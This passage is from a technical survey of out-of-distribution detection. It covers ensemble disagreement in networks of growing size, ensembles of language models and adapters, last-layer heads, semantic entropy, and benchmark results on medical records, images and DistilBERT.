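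The second test removed a group of patients from the training set and treated them as unfamiliar. The groups included newborns, emergency admissions, patients of one sex or ethnicity, and patients with particular diagnoses such as epilepsy. The newborns, whose features differed most from everyone else's, were detectable. Every method, including the two models of the input data, failed to detect the other groups.

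Some of these failures may not be errors. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that many held-out patients lie among the training patients in feature space, so their records are not improbable under the training distribution. But missing a group can still matter. The models predicted deaths among emergency admissions with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, and because detection of this group was barely better than chance, these poorer predictions would have come without a warning. However, deaths among emergency patients may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

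The third test used one hospital collection as unfamiliar data for models trained on the other. The two collections hardly overlap in feature space, so detection should have been easy. The models of the input data did best. The anchored ensemble and the factorised Gaussian also did comparatively well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. Mortality predictions transferred well between the collections, so missed detections would have done less harm.

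In these tests, a method's success on one kind of shift didn't reliably predict its success on another. The anchored ensemble, for example, detected scaled features well but missed most of the unfamiliar patient groups. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 25 to 100 units, so the results don't show how larger models would behave on medical records.

### What an AUROC of 0.90 means in use

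A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. *OODD* (2025) lists nearest neighbours with an AUROC of 0.902 and an FPR95 of 34.13% on ImageNet's far sets. Under OpenOOD's convention, OOD inputs are the positive class, so a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 34.13% of familiar images.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. The table shows the results at the published rates for far and near images. On near images, the same method had an AUROC of 0.711 and an FPR95 of 70.87%.

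| | Far images | Near images |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images caught | 95 | 95 |
| OOD images missed | 5 | 5 |
| Familiar images flagged | 3,379 | 7,016 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.7% | 1.3% |

With far images, a person checking the flagged images would look at about 37 for each OOD image found, compared with 100 if they picked images at random. The detector is more useful for deciding which images to accept, because only 5 of the 6,526 unflagged images are OOD, or 0.08% instead of the original 1%. However, it also rejects a third of the familiar images.

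AUROC alone doesn't determine how many more OOD images a stricter threshold would miss, so suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two Gaussians with the same variance. With an AUROC of 0.90, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images catches about 57% of the OOD ones. In the same batch of 10,000, this threshold would produce 57 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and miss 43 OOD images. Under this assumption, catching 95% of OOD images while flagging 5% of familiar ones would require an AUROC of about 0.99, and only about 16% of the alarms in this batch would be correct.

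## Sampled uncertainty in large pretrained and language models

With large pretrained models, it is harder to establish which inputs are unfamiliar, and sampling takes much more compute. An engineer who trains a CIFAR-10 classifier has all 50,000 training images, but companies train language models on much of the public web and often don't disclose exactly what they used, so a tester can rarely show that a prompt is far from the training data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested public models on web pages from August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. But unseen text isn't necessarily out-of-distribution. A football report from that month may be quite probable under the distribution that produced older ones.

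A deep ensemble also needs several full training runs, which few organisations could afford for a large language model. Storage is a burden too, since ten copies of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Why larger networks might disagree less

Even if someone trained the copies, they might agree too much to be useful. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network may itself act as an ensemble, which would make separately trained copies more alike.

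Suppose that half the networks in a large, real ensemble give "cat" a probability of 0.99 for an unfamiliar image, and the other half give it 0.01. If we sort the networks into groups at random and treat each group's average prediction as a single model, the mutual information across all the networks splits exactly into disagreement between groups and disagreement within them.

| Networks per group | Between groups | Within groups |
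|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| 10 | 0.07 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 100 | 0.007 bits | 0.91 bits |

As the groups grow, every group's average approaches 0.5, so the groups stop disagreeing with each other and the disagreement within them looks like ambiguity. A detector that measured only the disagreement between groups would treat the image as familiar, but one based on entropy would flag it because the entropy of each average is still close to 1 bit.

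Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens within one large network. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, and many image classifiers average their features over different parts of the image. Each large network would then correspond to one of the groups above, and an ensemble of large networks to a set of groups. Kirsch says that the experiments don't prove this explanation.

Kirsch also uses neural tangent kernel theory to argue that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights. This is too strong, because training need not remove initial differences that don't affect predictions on the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the training objective determines the predictor completely, disagreement between networks disappears with enough training, even where real uncertainty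 remains. Otherwise, the disagreement comes from the random initial weights, and its size depends on their scale.

A linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the second case. If the only training input is (1, 0), with label 1, gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 and never changes w₂. The output at the unfamiliar input (0, 1) is therefore the initial value of w₂, so the ensemble's predictions there have the same standard deviation as the initial weights. If that standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 1, the predictions nearly agree, although the training data are no more informative about that input.

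### Whether detection gets worse

Kirsch first tested explicit groups by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. On images of house numbers, mutual information fell as the groups grew, and the AUROC fell modestly. But larger groups also meant fewer groups, and two groups give a much noisier measure of disagreement than 24, so averaging within groups may not explain the whole decline.

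In a more direct test, Kirsch widened the networks, training ten at each width on MNIST digits and using images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

| Width | Average mutual information, clothing minus digits | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
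| ×32 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap in disagreement between clothing and digits nearly halved, but detection improved slightly. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank, and disagreement on the digits shrank as well. A threshold chosen for the small networks would miss more of the clothing if reused for the large ones.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied network size and the number of training images for both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They expected disagreement to grow with network size, because more parameters allow more ways of fitting the data, but it often shrank. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was below 0.5, worse than chance, both for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many.

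Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data, the combination closest to a pretrained model. The resemblance is loose, though, because these were simple fully connected networks.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single wide MNIST network by training ten masks, each of which removed some of the network's weights. The training made the masks as different as possible while keeping each resulting sub-network good at classifying digits. The sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This fits the hypothesis, but the training rewarded different masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The sub-networks' average prediction was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy.

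### How disagreement changes in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement between language models by how much pooling their predictions reduces the loss. They averaged the models' log-probabilities for the next token, rescaled the result so that the probabilities sum to 1, and subtracted the loss of this pooled prediction from the models' average loss. The difference, which they call the spread, is zero if the models agree completely. Mutual information showed similar trends.

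Across several families of models, the spread fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times as large would therefore keep between 63% and 83% of the spread, which is too slow a decline to call a "collapse".

The spread leaves out errors that all the models share. The average loss above the irreducible minimum, which comes from randomness in the text, has two parts:

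avoidable loss = spread + avoidable loss of the pooled prediction

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement fell more slowly than the rest of the avoidable loss in every family they fitted, so it accounted for a growing share of that loss as models grew. In one family, the exponents were 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for the rest. At those rates, if disagreement started at 20% of the avoidable loss, it would be about 23% in models ten times as large. The exact share depends on the irreducible loss, which can only be estimated.

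The spread was higher on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, though it fell gradually as models got larger. The higher spread is encouraging for detection, since some of these formats were unfamiliar to some of the models. But a higher average doesn't show how reliably the spread would separate individual unfamiliar passages from familiar ones. Hard-to-predict tokens also account for more of the spread in larger models, so familiar but unpredictable text could cause false alarms.

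### Sampling without training every copy

One way to save computation is to train a single model for a while and then split it into several, which continue on the same data in different orders. In small character-level models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share of the spread lost, compared with fully separate training, was roughly

0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the models share. Splitting halfway loses about 63% of the spread. For ten models, this takes 5.5 training runs' worth of computation instead of ten, so it saves 45% of the computation but loses well over half of the disagreement.

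Low-rank adapters (LoRA) take far less computation. For each chosen weight matrix, they train two narrow matrices and add their product to the fixed pretrained weights. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble can then consist of one large model and several small adapters.

The adapters disagreed even less than models that split late in training. When both started from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through, pairs of adapters had between a quarter and half the spread of pairs whose weights all kept changing. By the formula above, the late split keeps only about 30% of the full spread, so the adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that another study found favourable diversity and calibration for adapter ensembles in classification, but it compared them with other models fine-tuned from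 a shared network, not with independently pretrained ones.

A last-layer ensemble shares even more by putting several linear output layers, or heads, on one frozen network, so each input needs only one pass through the large part of the model. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) studies why such heads tend to become nearly identical. It attributes this to gradients that pass through the shared layers, but those layers were frozen in most of its experiments. A simpler explanation is that, with fixed features, the training loss of a linear head is convex, so training pulls every head towards the same solution.

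Forcing the heads' weights to point in different directions helps only partly, because different weights can still give similar predictions. Gillis and colleagues instead give each head a small intermediate layer and penalise correlations between the heads' intermediate outputs. The penalty is

(1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

where K is the number of heads, D is the number of intermediate outputs per head, N is the number of examples, and Z holds the intermediate outputs after their means have been subtracted. The penalty is zero when these outputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

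They compared 32 heads with other detectors on the same frozen ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs, with the heads scored by mutual information.

| Detector | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Heads with different weight directions | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.859 | 0.909 |
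| Nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.934 |

The penalty clearly improved the heads, but only to about the level of the original network's softmax confidence. On a weaker network, trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, the penalty made detection worse. The variance between ten heads' predictions rose from 0.00005 to 0.0093, about 40% of a deep ensemble's, but the AUROC for detecting the other five classes fell from 0.644 to 0.591, below a single network's 0.623. Increasing the heads' disagreement helps only if it rises more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

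Quint's method, which perturbs a hidden layer and corrects the next one, did better on a pretrained vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters. On ImageNet, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.735 on near out-of-distribution images and 0.860 on far ones, and using 20 perturbed versions of the network raised these to 0.765 and 0.879. Only the last block differed between versions, so prediction was barely slower. Mahalanobis distance was still better, at 0.788 and 0.926. Quint found that Mahalanobis distance separated near images best along directions in which the features of familiar images hardly vary, whereas the perturbations mostly changed the features along directions in which they vary a lot.

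### Sampling answers and sampling weights

A language model can also produce different answers to the same question without any change in its weights, because the software draws each token at random according to probabilities the model computes. Repeating the question therefore measures the spread of one model's output distribution, whereas sampled uncertainty as defined earlier compares different models.

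Variation in one model's repeated answers and disagreement between models can give opposite results. If one model always answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia and another always answers "Sydney", each model's answers agree, but the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model is 1 bit. If the request is to name a random fruit, two models may each give many different answers but have identical output distributions, so the mutual information is zero.

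Counting different strings would exaggerate the variation in answers, since one fact can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy corrects for this. To compute it, one samples several answers, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy over the groups. For example, five answers about Australia's capital might be:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Canberra |
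| "It's Canberra." | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | Sydney |
| "I think it's Melbourne." | Melbourne |

The group shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. Treating all five strings as different would give 2.32 bits. Some versions weight each group by the model's probabilities for its answers instead of by the number of answers.

Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors brought the method wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They used it to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, and did not claim that it catches errors a model makes consistently. If all five answers were "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for five correct answers. Sampling more answers from the same model wouldn't reveal the error, but comparing its answers with those of other models might.

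Semantic entropy is also an imperfect measure of whether a question is unfamiliar. A model asked about an invented country may reply every time that it has never heard of the place, which is a good response but has zero semantic entropy. A request to name any river in France is familiar but has many correct answers, so its semantic entropy may be high.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that researchers typically test how well a score separates a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, so published AUROCs for these methods usually measure that rather than OOD detection. For example, *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) sampled answers from Falcon-40B to general-knowledge questions and had a second model judge whether they were correct. A good AUROC on such a test doesn't show that the score is higher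 for unfamiliar questions.

That study also considers possible answers that never appear in the sample. With five samples, there is a 59% chance of missing an answer with a probability of 10%. Taking more samples reduces this problem, but it also reduces the computation saved compared with using several models.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates uncertainty by combining the spread of one language model's answers with the disagreement between several models. Using existing models avoids having to train copies. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may share some mistakes.

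### Tests on unfamiliar text

Gillis et al. and Quint each tested weight sampling on unfamiliar text using DistilBERT, a small language model with about 67 million parameters. In both studies, the model sorted text into fixed classes, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

Gillis and colleagues put 32 heads on a frozen DistilBERT and trained them to recognise five topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. The near inputs were posts on five related topics, and the far inputs were posts with their words shuffled. Forcing the heads' weights to point in different directions raised the AUROC on shuffled posts from 0.825 to 0.881. The covariance penalty gave 0.886, a difference within the noise, and on the related topics it lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.752. Gillis and colleagues suggest that the frozen features weren't good enough for the extra diversity to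 help.

Quint started with a DistilBERT fine-tuned on Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, and used requests from another dataset, CLINC-OOS, as unfamiliar inputs. Energy is the only score in the table that needs no sampling.

| Method | AUROC, near requests | AUROC, far requests |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.917 | 0.982 |
| Perturbation with correction | 0.907 | 0.981 |
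| Perturbation without correction | 0.885 | 0.989 |

Energy detected unfamiliar requests best in both groups. The correction improved detection of near requests but slightly reduced it for far ones, where the uncorrected perturbations almost matched energy. However, the correction reduced the calibration error on familiar questions from 0.525 to 0.031.
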